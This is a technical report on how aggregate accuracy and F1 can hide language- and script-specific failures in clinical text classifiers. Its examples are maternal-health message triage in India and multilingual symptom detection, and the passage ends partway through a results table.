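# Performance gaps between languages in clinical text classification: measuring the failures that overall accuracy hides

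## How clinical text classifiers are scored and what one score hides

A clinical text classifier assigns a health-related text to one or more fixed categories, or classes. The text may be a doctor's note, a death certificate, a patient's text message or a social media post. The class may be a group of diagnoses, a level of urgency, a symptom or a suspected side effect of a drug. Some classifiers are language models that researchers have trained further on labeled notes. Others are general-purpose chat models given the text, instructions and a list of permitted answers.

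Research on software that processes medical text has focused heavily on English. In *Clinical Natural Language Processing in languages other than English*, Névéol, Dalianis and colleagues (2018) searched PubMed in January 2017 and found that the other languages they looked for made up almost 10% of the results. They still found work on drugs and adverse events in Bulgarian, Danish, French, Spanish and Swedish. They also describe IRIS, free software backed by the World Health Organization that converts death certificates in seven languages into the same international codes for causes of death.

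IRIS has a separate module for each language, but many newer systems use one model for all languages, usually because their patients write in more than one. Kenya's PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers, had enrolled more than 750,000 women by November 2021 and writes to each in her choice of English or Swahili. According to Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, its helpdesk software assigns every incoming message an intent and a priority, answers about 86% of cases automatically and passes the rest to staff. Rwanda's text service for COVID-19 patients isolating at home received messages in Kinyarwanda, English and other local languages, which *Natural language processing to evaluate texting conversations between patients and healthcare providers* later sorted by topic. In a service like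 PROMPTS, a woman whose message the software misreads may wait for a reply that a woman writing in another language gets at once. Whether this happens depends on the classifier's errors, which are usually reported as a single number.

### From counts to F1

An evaluation starts with texts whose correct class people have already decided, and compares the system's answers with theirs. The result is a confusion matrix, a table that counts, for each true class, which classes the system predicted. Take 100 messages, of which 10 are urgent:

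| True class | Predicted urgent | Predicted routine |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent (10) | 7 | 3 |
| Routine (90) | 7 | 83 |

The prevalence of a class is the share of texts that truly belong to it, here 10% for urgent. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the system gets right: 7 plus 83, or 90%. Recall is the share of texts truly in a class that the system puts there. For urgent messages it is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Precision runs the other way and is the share of texts the system puts in a class that truly belong there. The system flagged 14 messages as urgent and was right about 7, so its precision is 50%. (Medical papers often call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value". In a two-class problem, "specificity" is the recall of the other class.)

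F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. In the example, F1 is 0.58. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a system cannot get a high F1 by flagging every message, which gives perfect recall but poor precision, or by flagging only its highest-confidence message.

F1 also equals twice the hits divided by the sum of twice the hits, the false alarms and the misses. This formula leaves out the 83 routine messages that the system left alone, and it gives a miss the same weight as a false alarm. Neither property suits medicine very well. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examined 32 performance measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. It assessed whether the correct probabilities would, on average, get the best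 score, and whether each measure is either purely statistical or properly accounts for how serious different errors are. F1 was the only measure to fail on both counts. Accuracy is little better, since it also treats every error alike. The paper's running example is surgery for ovarian tumours, where doctors often recommend the more extensive operation once the risk of cancer reaches 10%. Choosing that threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a patient with cancer needed.

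### Averages over classes

F1 is calculated separately for each class, so a system with several classes has several F1 scores, which most papers combine into one. Macro-F1 is their unweighted average, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Weighted F1 weights each class by how common it is. In the example above, the routine class has an F1 of 0.94, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.76 and a weighted F1 of 0.91.

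The weighted F1 is very close to the accuracy of 90%, which is typical. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) analyses the mathematical properties of common measures and groups weighted F1 with accuracy because both depend on class prevalence. Unlike accuracy, weighted F1 can in some circumstances rise when a classifier makes an additional error. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer it, but it remains popular. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models on the triage of WhatsApp messages from mothers in India, used weighted F1 as a headline measure, though it also reported recall for emergencies alongside it.

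Macro-F1 can also mislead, because two different formulas share the name. One computes F1 for each class and averages the results. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the second is never lower than the first and can exceed it by as much as 0.5. One of their examples has 10,200 cases in two classes. The system correctly labels all 100 cases in the first class but only 100 of the 10,100 in the second, so it is right about 2% of the time. The average of the F1 scores is 0.02, but the other formula gives 0.505, which a hurried reader could take for the score of a mediocre but working system. Opitz and Burst recommend the average of F1 scores, and this report uses "macro-F1" in that sense throughout.

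Opitz reviewed 42 overview papers from recent classification competitions and found that only 23.8% included a formula for the measure they used. Nearly three quarters gave no reason for their choice of measure, or only that it was standard. The choice can determine which system wins. In a 2017 competition to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral, one of the two joint winners had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2% for the three classes. The fifth-place system had recalls of 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%, and higher accuracy than either winner. It looks like the better choice for an application that must not perform badly on any class. Opitz recommends reporting the recall of every class when there are few classes. Unlike precision and F1, recall carries over to a new dataset with a different mix of classes, provided the texts within each class are otherwise alike.

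### Confidence and deferral

Many classifiers attach a confidence to each label, and some services act on it. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of texts. Suppose a classifier labels 100 notes, which fall into two bins. The first has 60 notes with an average confidence of 90%, and 45 of them (75%) are labeled correctly. The second has 40 notes with an average confidence of 60%, and 24 of them (60%) are labeled correctly. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

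Pooling languages can make calibration error look lower than it is in any one of them. Suppose a system always reports 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time in one language and 70% in another, with equally many notes in each. The pooled calibration error is zero, even though the error in each language is 10 percentage points.

Deferral means passing a case to a person instead of accepting the system's label, and the acceptance rate is the share of cases the system labels without a person. Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, tested deferral on 5,000 orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi. With every label accepted, accuracy was 71.5%. When a set of fixed rules deferred the doubtful cases, the system kept 72.3% of the notes and labelled 84.4% of those correctly. Deferral reduced the number of wrong labels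 accepted from 1,425 to about 560 and left about 1,385 notes for staff to read, of which the system would have labelled about 520 correctly. That is reasonable if staff have the time. But the acceptance rate and the accuracy on accepted cases are averages over three languages, and a clinic would want to know both figures for each language.

### The sum behind overall accuracy

Every text in a multilingual test set has one language and, in the simplest case, one true class. So the correct answers can be counted cell by cell, with one cell for each pair of language and class. The number of correct answers in a cell, divided by the total number of texts, factors into three ratios: texts in the language over all texts, texts of the class in that language over texts in the language, and correct answers over texts of the class in that language. Adding up the cells gives an exact identity:

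accuracy = sum over all languages and classes of (share of the language) × (prevalence of the class in that language) × (recall of the class in that language)

When a text can carry several labels at once, such as fever and cough, the identity holds for each label separately, with each treated as a yes-or-no question.

With one language and two classes, this is a familiar formula from medical testing, in which accuracy equals sensitivity times prevalence plus specificity times (1 − prevalence). Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, derive it for models that predict whether a chemical is toxic, and they point out that prevalence describes the test set, while sensitivity and specificity describe the model. In the multilingual version, the first two factors also describe the data, and only the third depends on how well the system classifies text.

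The product of the first two factors is the most that a cell can add to accuracy. If a language supplies 5% of the texts and a class makes up 2% of that language, the cell's weight is one in a thousand. Overall accuracy would differ by only a tenth of a percentage point between a system that found all of those texts and one that found none. In the full corpus that Ali and colleagues collected, 1,176 of the 134,979 notes are Hindi notes about spinal complaints. A classifier that got every one of those wrong would lose 0.9 points of accuracy, which is about the size of difference that people dismiss when they compare two models. The same failure on the 25,393 Punjabi spinal notes would lower accuracy by almost 19 points.

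Overall accuracy is most sensitive to the common classes in the languages with the most examples, so a developer who tunes a system to raise it will tend to improve those classes first. But clinical systems are very often built to detect a rare class.

### Two languages with the same accuracy

Besides the problem of small cells, errors in different cells can cancel out, so that even a large failure leaves the total unchanged.

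Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 notes in language A and 1,000 in language B, and 100 notes in each language are urgent. A classifier finds 80 of the urgent notes in A and raises 180 false alarms. In B, it finds 20 and raises 120 false alarms.

| | Language A | Language B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent notes found | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| False alarms | 180 of 900 | 120 of 900 | 300 of 1,800 |
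| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Recall, urgent | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Recall, routine | 80% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Precision, urgent | 30.8% | 14.3% | 25% |
| F1, urgent | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The system makes 200 errors in each language. In B it misses 60 more urgent notes than in A and raises 60 fewer false alarms, and these differences cancel out in accuracy because it counts both kinds of error equally. In the identity, the four cells contribute 4 points (A, urgent), 36 points (A, routine), 1 point (B, urgent) and 39 points (B, routine), which add up to 80.

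An evaluator who suspects a language problem and breaks accuracy down by language gets 80% for both, and may well stop there. One who suspects a problem with the rare class and computes recall by class over all 2,000 notes gets 50% for urgent notes. That figure is misleading because it averages over the two languages and matches the recall in neither. The natural response to it would be to lower the threshold for urgency in both languages, which would give the staff who read language A even more false alarms. The 60-point gap in urgent recall between the languages appears only in a table that splits the results by both language and class.

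Macro-F1 for each language would have shown a problem, at 0.66 against 0.53, but not which class was responsible or in which direction the errors ran. Weighted F1 differs by two points, which a reader could easily attribute to chance.

If a missed urgent note does as much harm as nine false alarms, as in the tumour example, then the errors in A do as much harm as 360 false alarms and those in B as much as 840. Accuracy weights the two kinds of error equally, which few clinics would do. A triage desk's clinicians should settle the right ratio for it. For the tumour decision, Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries chose acceptable thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%.

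Accuracy is a poor guide here. A program that labelled every note routine without reading it would score 90% in both languages, higher than the system in the table. And if urgent notes were rarer, accuracy would make B look like the better-served language. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* points out that when sensitivity is lower than specificity, accuracy rises as the condition gets rarer, and that when the two are equal, accuracy does not change. Sensitivity and specificity are both 80% in A, but they are 20% and 86.7% in B. If 1% of notes were urgent instead of 10%, accuracy would still be 80% in A but would rise to 86% in B, where the system would still miss four out of five urgent notes.

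The remedy is called disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting results separately for subgroups. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) give the example of a test set with 90 cases from one group and 10 from another. A system that is always right about the first group and always wrong about the second has an accuracy of 90%, and splitting the results by group is enough to reveal the failure. They also discuss Gender Shades, a study of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software's error rates were higher for women with darker skin than for women overall or people with darker skin overall, so the researchers had to split the results by both gender and skin tone to find the highest error rates. In the two-language example, the results likewise have to be split by both language and class.

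Splitting the results by both language and symptom leaves few texts in each group. Twelve languages and eight symptoms make 96 groups, and recall computed from two dozen texts has a wide margin of error.

### Averaging over languages or pooling the texts

People can correctly calculate different F1 scores for urgent notes from the same results, depending on how they combine the groups. In the example, F1 is 0.444 in A and 0.167 in B, and the average of the two is 0.306. Computing F1 once over all 2,000 pooled notes gives 0.333. Averaging the precisions and the recalls separately, then computing F1 from those two averages, gives 0.311.

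The differences can be much larger. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, found the same problem in cross-validation, which splits a dataset into parts and tests on each part in turn. For one rare topic in a collection of news articles, with 15 positive cases among 1,504, they got an F1 of 58% from the pooled counts, 69% from averaging F1 over the four parts, and 73% from averaging precision and recall first and then computing F1. Most of the papers they looked at did not specify which method was used. For accuracy, pooling and averaging give the same result when the parts are equal in size, but they can differ when some languages have more cases than others. In the example from Barocas and colleagues, the pooled accuracy is 90% and the average of the two groups is 50%.

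The pooled F1 is a weighted average of the languages' F1 scores. Each language is weighted by the number of notes that truly belong to the class plus the number that the system flags, which gives 100 + 260 = 360 for A and 100 + 140 = 240 for B. Language B counts for less because the system flags so few notes in it, which is also why so many of its urgent notes are missed. Pooling therefore gives less weight to languages in which the system flags few notes.

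The folds in cross-validation are random slices of one population, so it makes sense to look for the single best estimate of performance. Languages are not interchangeable in this way, so pooling all the texts and averaging over languages measure different things. The pooled score describes performance on the whole mixture of texts, and it changes if the mixture changes. The average over languages gives a language with 200 texts the same weight as one with 20,000, which is fairer to its speakers but makes the result more sensitive to noise from the small sample.

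Scoring all the texts together sometimes gives nearly the same result as averaging the scores for each language. Jannah, Nishiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Disparities in Large Language Model–Based Symptom Detection for Global Disease Surveillance*, tested GPT-5 on 640 short posts in each of twelve languages. The macro-F1 over all 7,680 texts was 0.761, and the unweighted average of the twelve language scores is 0.759. The two figures are close partly because the posts are translations of one another, so every language has the same number of texts and the same mix of symptoms. Notes that doctors in different places wrote in their own languages may differ in both respects, so a paper that uses such notes needs to state which method it used.

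### Three kinds of failure

Ali and colleagues warn that aggregate scores can hide confusion that depends on the class and instability that depends on the language. It also helps to distinguish low scores in a language from answers that change with the language, because the two need different tests.

Class-conditional confusion is a pattern of errors that depends on the true class, and it can occur within a single language. Khullar and colleagues averaged the results of four leading models on English messages and found that the models labelled 20.2% of the messages that were not emergencies as "insufficient information" and only 2.5% as "emergency". Recall alone would not reveal this pattern, because it measures how many texts in a class the system missed, not which labels it gave them. Those labels can matter a great deal. If a system finds 70% of emergencies in each of two languages, it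 might label the rest "insufficient information" in one language, so the mother gets a follow-up question, and "non-emergency" in the other, so she gets a leaflet on breastfeeding. Recall is the same in both cases, so readers need the full row of the confusion matrix for each language to see the difference.

Language-conditional performance is a score computed separately for the texts in each language, which shows whether a model does worse in some of them. *HealMed* (2026) compared 14 models in nine languages on medical questions with fixed answers and on judging whether one statement follows from another. Neither task uses clinical notes, but the scoring is the same. The five proprietary models were the most accurate and also the most even, with gaps of 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points between better-resourced and less-resourced languages, so a model can be both accurate and stable across languages.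 Among the other models, a high average did not guarantee stability, and three models with specialist medical training had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points. Grouping the languages by resources also hid large differences between individual languages, just as a single overall score can.

Language instability is a change in the system's answer when only the language or script of the text changes. It can occur even when scores are equal across languages. Suppose 100 patients have notes in two languages, and a system labels 80 correctly in each. If the 20 errors fall on the same patients both times, and there are only two classes, every patient gets the same label in either language. If no patient is mislabeled in both languages, 40 of the 100 get a label that depends on the language of their note. Accuracy is 80% in each language in both cases. With a suitable spread of errors, the two languages'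 confusion matrices can also be identical, so scores broken down by language and class will not reveal the problem.

To find out whether a classifier answers differently when the same content is in another language, an evaluator has to compare its answers for each patient across languages. This requires a parallel test set, which has the same content in every language and is usually made by translation. A natural test set, in which people wrote each text in their own language, has no matching texts to compare. Using translations, Jannah and colleagues found that for 296 of their 640 posts, GPT-5 made a mistake in at least one language and did not give the same set of answers in all twelve.

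## Maternal health messages in native and Latin script

A separate score for each language can still combine results for native-script and Latin-script text. Many people in India type their own language in Latin letters. A Hindi speaker may write "aap kaise hain" ("how are you?") instead of using Devanagari, the script of printed Hindi. This romanised text has no fixed spelling. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) points out that no large, well-organised collection captures the spellings people really use, which leaves language models with little of this text to learn from.

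Khullar and colleagues studied how this affects triage. Their dataset, from December 2025, has 3,153 WhatsApp messages that mothers and caregivers sent to a maternal health organisation in India. The messages are in English, Hindi, Kannada, Telugu, Punjabi, Marathi and Nepali. People usually wrote in Latin letters even when the language has its own script, romanising 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones. A Hindi score that doesn't separate the two scripts therefore mostly measures performance on romanised Hindi.

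The models had to give each message one of three labels. "Emergency" covers anything that could plausibly need immediate care. "Non-emergency" covers symptoms that clearly do not, along with questions about diet, vaccination dates and paperwork. "Insufficient information" is for messages too vague to judge. The full prompt listed emergency symptoms and included triage rules. Two of these were to prefer "emergency" when unsure whether to choose it or "insufficient information", and not to penalise informal or ungrammatical messages.

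The paper's first version gives F1 scores for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. The averages across these five models are as follows.

| Language | F1, native script | F1, romanised | Average gap | Range of gaps across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 80.4 | 76.6 | 4 | 2.5 to 5.1 |
| Punjabi | 82.5 | 70.9 | 12 | 4.1 to 16.0 |
| Telugu | 79.6 | 65.5 | 14 | 8.3 to 23.9 |
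| Nepali | 75.7 | 61.4 | 14 | 9.5 to 19.4 |
| Kannada | 79.8 | 63.0 | 17 | 6.7 to 26.4 |
| Marathi | 76.8 | 59.8 | 17 | 9.7 to 26.0 |

In the revised version, the largest gap in weighted F1 is 24 points. English averaged 79.6 in the first version, in the middle of the range for the native scripts. So these models handled Telugu in Telugu script about as well as English, and most of the apparent gap between languages is due to script.

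Latin letters alone cannot explain the pattern, because Hindi, Marathi and Nepali all use Devanagari as their native script, yet their gaps are 4, 17 and 14 points. Models' exposure to romanised text in each language is a better explanation. Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gap*, note that romanised Hindi is far more common in public text collections than romanised Telugu or Kannada. They asked four models, including the more recent Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to write in all three romanised languages, and every model got its best automatic score in Hindi. The task was writing, not triage, and the paper's main finding is that such automatic scores are unreliable. But native speakers also rated the Hindi responses highest, with an average of 9.4 out of 12, against 7.1 for Kannada and 6.9 for Telugu.

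The five models did much better on romanised messages that included some English, with an F1 of 80.3, compared with 70.4 on those without. In "bleeding ho rahi hai", for example, the key word is in English. Some of the difference may come from the languages themselves, if Hindi speakers mix in English more often than Marathi speakers do.

### The confusion table

F1 does not show which errors make up the gap. The revised version has a confusion table for each script, averaged over four leading models. Each row below adds up to 100%.

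| True class | Script | Labelled emergency | Labelled non-emergency | Labelled insufficient information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Native | 66.8% | 21.2% | 12.0% |
| Emergency | Romanised | 65.4% | 15.3% | 19.3% |
| Non-emergency | Native | 3.8% | 83.4% | 12.8% |
| Non-emergency | Romanised | 7.4% | 67.4% | 25.2% |

Emergency recall differs by only 1.4 points between the two scripts. Non-emergency recall falls by 16 points, mainly because the share of routine messages that the models labelled "insufficient information" doubles. False alarms also double, but from a low base.

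The identity from the previous section lets us estimate how much each row contributes to the accuracy gap. Suppose a third of the messages are emergencies, and ignore the third class, which is tiny. Accuracy would then be about 11 points lower for romanised messages. Emergencies would account for only half a point of that, so the overall gap would be a very poor measure of missed emergencies.

Based on the emergency row, the models would miss slightly fewer emergencies per 1,000 in native script (332) than in romanised text (346), but they would label more of the native-script ones "non-emergency" (212, against 153). Labelling an emergency "non-emergency" is the more dangerous mistake, since "insufficient information" should at least lead to a follow-up question. Whether women who write in native script are less safe depends on how quickly the service follows up, which a test of labels cannot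 measure.

A smaller test of a chatbot with different labels shows the same thing. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a maternal health assistant on 150 queries in each of English, Hindi and Assamese. Its labels distinguish immediate emergencies from cases that need care the same day. The system failed to give the top label to a similar number of immediate emergencies in each language: five in English, seven in Hindi and six in Assamese. It sent all five of the English cases to same-day care, but missed one of the Hindi emergencies and three of the Assamese ones altogether. With counts this low, another set of queries could easily rank the languages differently.

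Most of the errors are messages wrongly labelled "insufficient information", the class for which the table's evidence is weakest. Only 2.4% of the messages in the dataset truly belong to this class, which is about 76 messages across seven languages and two scripts. That is too few to tell how well the models recognise such messages in any one language, but enough to tell that the models overuse the label. If 2.4% also holds for romanised messages, a model that used the label at the rates above would be wrong about nine times in ten when it did so, even if it found every message that truly lacked sufficient information.

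That conclusion depends on the human labels, and the boundary between a routine question and a vague one is a matter of judgement. For one of the study's examples, "Tika kb lgega isko" ("When will this one get the vaccine?"), the annotators chose "non-emergency" and Claude 4.5 chose "insufficient information". The message leaves out who "this one" is and how old the child is, so the model's answer is wrong under the rules but not absurd. Khullar and colleagues checked agreement between annotators on only 16 or 17 messages per cell, so one disagreement changes the agreement rate by about six percentage points.

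A larger check in a similar service found considerable disagreement between clinicians. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, had two clinicians independently label 769 real queries as emergency or not. The clinicians agreed on 83%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.63. A third label for vague messages would probably have lowered agreement.

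The models labelled 20.2% of routine English messages "insufficient information". That rate is closer to the romanised figure than to the native-script one, even though English is the most common language in the models' training data. Perhaps the people who wrote in English sent shorter or vaguer messages. If so, differences in what people write could also explain part of the gap between the scripts.

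### Separating the script from the message

The real messages in the two scripts came from different people with different questions. The study illustrates the problem by comparing "Tika kb lgega isko" with a native-script Hindi message that the model labelled correctly. But the native-script message, about when children should get vaccinated, is also a clearer question.

To hold the content fixed, Khullar and colleagues built a parallel test set from 453 prompts in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations that physicians helped to grade. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) also arrives at 453, the number of HealthBench's 482 conversations about emergency referral for which the physicians' majority settled on exactly one class. These comprise 139 emergencies, 180 conditional emergencies and 134 non-emergencies.

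On the parallel set, the models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanised version. Because the content was the same in both scripts, this is better evidence that script affects performance than anything in the real messages. It also suggests that script may not explain the whole gap of about 8.6 points in the real messages.

But the difference between 8.6 and 5.4 can't simply be attributed to content, because the classes also differ. "Conditional emergency" makes up 40% of the HealthBench prompts, while "insufficient information" is 2.4% of the WhatsApp messages. A model also translated the prompts. Its romanised text is probably tidier than a message with "krna" for "karna" and "kb" for "kab", which would make the gap too small, but poor translations would make it too large. When Sharma and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for romanised Telugu, 24 of its 142 responses contained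 Telugu script, and Qwen3.5 returned 16 of its 142 in English. GPT-5.5 made neither mistake in Telugu, so the choice of translator matters. Native speakers would have to check the prompts to establish how translation affected the gap.

Another control, script normalisation, converts all the real messages to one script before classifying them. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o convert romanised messages back to native script and, separately, translate messages in both scripts into English. They then reran the triage with two models.

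| Input to the classifier | F1, GPT-4o | F1, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Native script | 81.3 | 77.6 |
| Native script, translated into English | 81.4 | 78.1 |
| Romanised | 75.3 | 73.0 |
| Romanised, translated into English | 77.5 | 76.0 |
| Romanised, converted to native script | 80.1 | 76.4 |

Converting Latin-script messages to native script closed about 80% of the performance gap for GPT-4o and 74% for Llama 4. Translating them into English closed less of the gap, especially for GPT-4o, and translating native-script messages hardly affected performance. The paper suggests that conversion preserves clinical nuance better than translation, which can alter the meaning.

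The gain after conversion is good evidence that most of the gap does not come from romanised messages describing harder cases, since harder cases should have stayed hard. However, GPT-4o does more than swap letters. It has to work out what a misspelt word was meant to be, and it may also tidy the sentence or fill in something the writer left out. The gain could come partly from that editing.

A test on Bangla dialects suggests that this interpretation is essential. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) romanised Bangla text by fixed rules and then applied the rules in reverse. The reversal recovered almost none of the lost performance. It also reconstructed the text poorly, with between 14% and 21% of characters wrong and at most 14% of texts restored exactly. The paper concludes that romanisation destroys information. This is true for rules that process one letter at a time, because they cannot distinguish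 Bangla letters that share a Latin spelling. A language model can often use the rest of the sentence to choose between them, as GPT-4o seems to have done with the Indian messages. A clinic that plans to normalise its messages should therefore test its chosen converter in each language.

The cause of the gap is less clear. Khullar and colleagues attribute it largely to spelling and to tokenisation, the splitting of text into the short pieces (tokens) that a model reads. In *5-Dialects-BN*, however, romanised Bangla broke into fewer tokens than Bangla script, about 0.40 per character compared with 1.25 for Llama 3.1, which suggests that the difficulty does not come from splitting romanised text into more pieces. Unfamiliar and inconsistent spelling seems a more likely cause.

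### Failing to understand and failing to classify

A model can mislabel a message because it misinterprets the words, or because it interprets them correctly but chooses the wrong class. Fixing the first error requires script conversion, translation or more training text, while fixing the second requires clearer rules or examples.

The first version of the study firmly attributed the errors to classification rather than comprehension. It asked each model for a short explanation along with the label, and the explanations often paraphrased romanised messages correctly. One woman asked in romanised Hindi what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o described this as a general inquiry with no symptoms, which is a fair description of a non-emergency, but labelled the message "insufficient information".

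Explanations of this kind are weak evidence about how a model reached its answer, especially when the model gives the label first, as several of the study's prompts required. The explanations do show that the model could extract the meaning from the message.

A reasoning trace from the parallel set is more convincing, because the model worked through the case before answering. The patient had stomach pain and a fever three days after colon surgery, which the physicians classed as an emergency. Given the romanised Hindi version, the model correctly identified the surgery, the pain and the fever, and noted that they could be signs of infection. Although it understood every important fact, it still chose "conditionally emergent" because the message did not describe how severe the symptoms were.

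One trace cannot establish how common outright misreading is, and the rate should vary by language. Khullar and colleagues' revised analysis therefore compares Hindi with Telugu instead of treating romanised text as a single category. Models have been trained on a lot of romanised Hindi and lose only about 4 points on it, so outright misreading is probably relatively rare there. It is more likely in Telugu, because the gap is 14 points and some models write romanised Telugu poorly.

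Jagga and colleagues work at Noora Health, a non-profit whose nurses answer questions from Indian families over WhatsApp. Citing the script gap, they have Gemini 2.5 Flash translate every query into English before triage. Even without the script difference, their original system, which gave the model the translations and a list of danger signs, found only 56.5% of the 147 emergencies in the test set. When they replaced the list with the detailed rules that their clinicians follow, keeping the same model and translations, recall rose to 83.7% and precision fell from 65.4% to 58.6%.

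Many emergencies at Noora Health were therefore missed because the model lacked the organisation's own rules, such as when leg pain in pregnancy is urgent, and not because of Latin script. Noora Health now uses the model only to extract symptoms and context, then makes the decision with a fixed set of rules. This version has a recall of 81.0% and a precision of 62.0%. It also has no "insufficient information" label, so the most common error in the script study cannot occur, though nurses still have to ask patients for missing details.

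Recall in the new system ranges from 73% in Punjabi to 87% in Telugu, with English at 77%. The results show no sign that languages needing translation do worse, but the Punjabi figure comes from 11 emergencies and its 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 100%. The paper does not split the results by script, so it cannot show whether translation closed the gap between native and Latin script.

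A model may label the same message differently on different runs, so some wrong labels don't reflect a consistent failure to read or classify the message. The flip rate is the share of texts whose label changes between two runs. Khullar and colleagues measured it at different settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's output. If changing the script flips 10% of labels, that is strong evidence that script affects the labels when changing the temperature flips only 1%, but weak evidence when it flips 9%.

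Total scores are a poor substitute for this check. Jagga and colleagues ran the same configurations three times on their validation set, and recall stayed between 86.1% and 87.0%, but scores can be that steady while individual messages switch between right and wrong. If flip rates were high, a majority vote over several runs would be a partial remedy. It would help with messages that the model labels correctly in most runs, but not with those that get the same wrong label every time.

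Different models also disagreed more about romanised messages. All five models in the first version chose the same label for 63.9% of English messages, 60.4% of native-script messages and 52.2% of romanised messages. A service could use such disagreement to pick out messages for a nurse to read, but it would have to run five models on every message.

The study's other measure of uncertainty is harder to interpret. It is how widely two smaller open models spread their predictions over the next token of a message. The spread was greater for romanised text than for native script (5.6 bits against 3.6 in GPT-OSS-20B, and 4.6 against 1.7 in Qwen2.5-14B). But in both models it was also greater for English than for native script, even though the models in the main test did as well on English as on most native scripts. Native-script words often break into many small tokens, and after the first few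 the rest are easy to predict, which lowers the average spread without making the message easier to triage.

### Extra help for uncertain messages

Khullar and colleagues tried to narrow the script gap with a script-aware prompt, which adds instructions about romanised text. GPT-4o's emergency recall fell when they used this prompt on every message. It rose when they used uncertainty-based selective routing, which gives the extra handling only to messages on which the model seems unsure and leaves its other labels unchanged.

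Simple arithmetic helps explain this result. At the average rates in the confusion table, a model labels 654 of 1,000 romanised emergencies correctly and misses 346. A new prompt that corrected 10% of the misses would catch about 35 more emergencies, but that gain would disappear if the prompt also made a little over 5% of the correct labels wrong. Using the new prompt only on uncertain messages leaves most of the correct labels unchanged.

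The same restriction limits routing, because an emergency that the model labels routine with high confidence is never rechecked. Routing also needs a threshold for "unsure", and one that suits Hindi may not suit Marathi. The result for the blanket prompt concerns GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may respond differently to the same instructions. A service should therefore measure emergency recall before and after any such change. Measuring weighted F1 is not enough, because it could improve through fewer unnecessary "insufficient information" labels even while emergency recall fell.

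### The estimate of 2 million errors

Khullar and colleagues warn that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million excess triage errors at their partner organisation. The figure is the product of 41 million people reached, the 56% of messages that are romanised and a performance gap of 8.6 points, which comes to 1.97 million.

This calculation assumes that every person reached sends one message, though many will never write and some will write often. It also treats a gap in F1 as a difference in error rates. These are different measures, though the two gaps may be close. Finally, it attributes the whole gap to script. With the 5.4-point gap from the parallel set, the same calculation gives 1.2 million.

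Noora Health's query volume allows a more realistic estimate. The study does not name its partner, but it shares an author with the paper by Jagga and colleagues, whose service receives more than 50,000 medical queries a month. If 56% of 50,000 queries were romanised, and every hundred of those produced 8.6 extra errors, the gap would add about 2,400 errors a month, or 29,000 a year. At that rate, reaching 2 million would take almost 70 years. The confusion table suggests that most of these errors would be routine questions that the system wrongly marked as too vague to answer.

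## Symptom detection in twelve languages

Public health agencies can use a text classifier to count how many people on social media say they have a symptom, and look for outbreaks in the counts. Jannah and colleagues designed their October 2026 test of GPT-5 around this use. The test uses the same 640 posts in every language, so differences in the results between languages can't come from people writing about different things, as they could with the WhatsApp messages.

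The posts come from MedWeb, a dataset that Japanese researchers made for a 2017 competition. Twitter's rules prevented them from sharing real tweets, so 80 people recruited online wrote imitation tweets in Japanese, using keywords common in real tweets about each symptom (Wakamiya, Morita and colleagues, 2019, *Tweet Classification Toward Twitter-Based Disease Surveillance*). Translators put the posts into English and Chinese, and later into the ten other languages that Jannah and colleagues used besides Japanese and English.

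Two annotators marked each post as positive or negative for eight symptoms and illnesses, so a post can be positive for several or for none. Every translation keeps the labels of its original. The *NTCIR-13 MedWeb Annotation Corpus Guideline* (Aramaki, Wakamiya and colleagues, 2017) requires annotators to count a symptom only if the writer or someone nearby had it at about the time of posting. A post about wearing a mask to avoid influenza is therefore negative. GPT-5 received a list of general labelling rules in English, followed by one post, and had to answer 0 or 1 for each symptom.

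| Language | Recall | Precision | Macro-F1 | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.770 | 0.888 | 0.812 | High |
| English | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.791 | High |
| French | 0.750 | 0.869 | 0.788 | High |
| Arabic | 0.736 | 0.878 | 0.784 | High |
| German | 0.737 | 0.873 | 0.783 | High |
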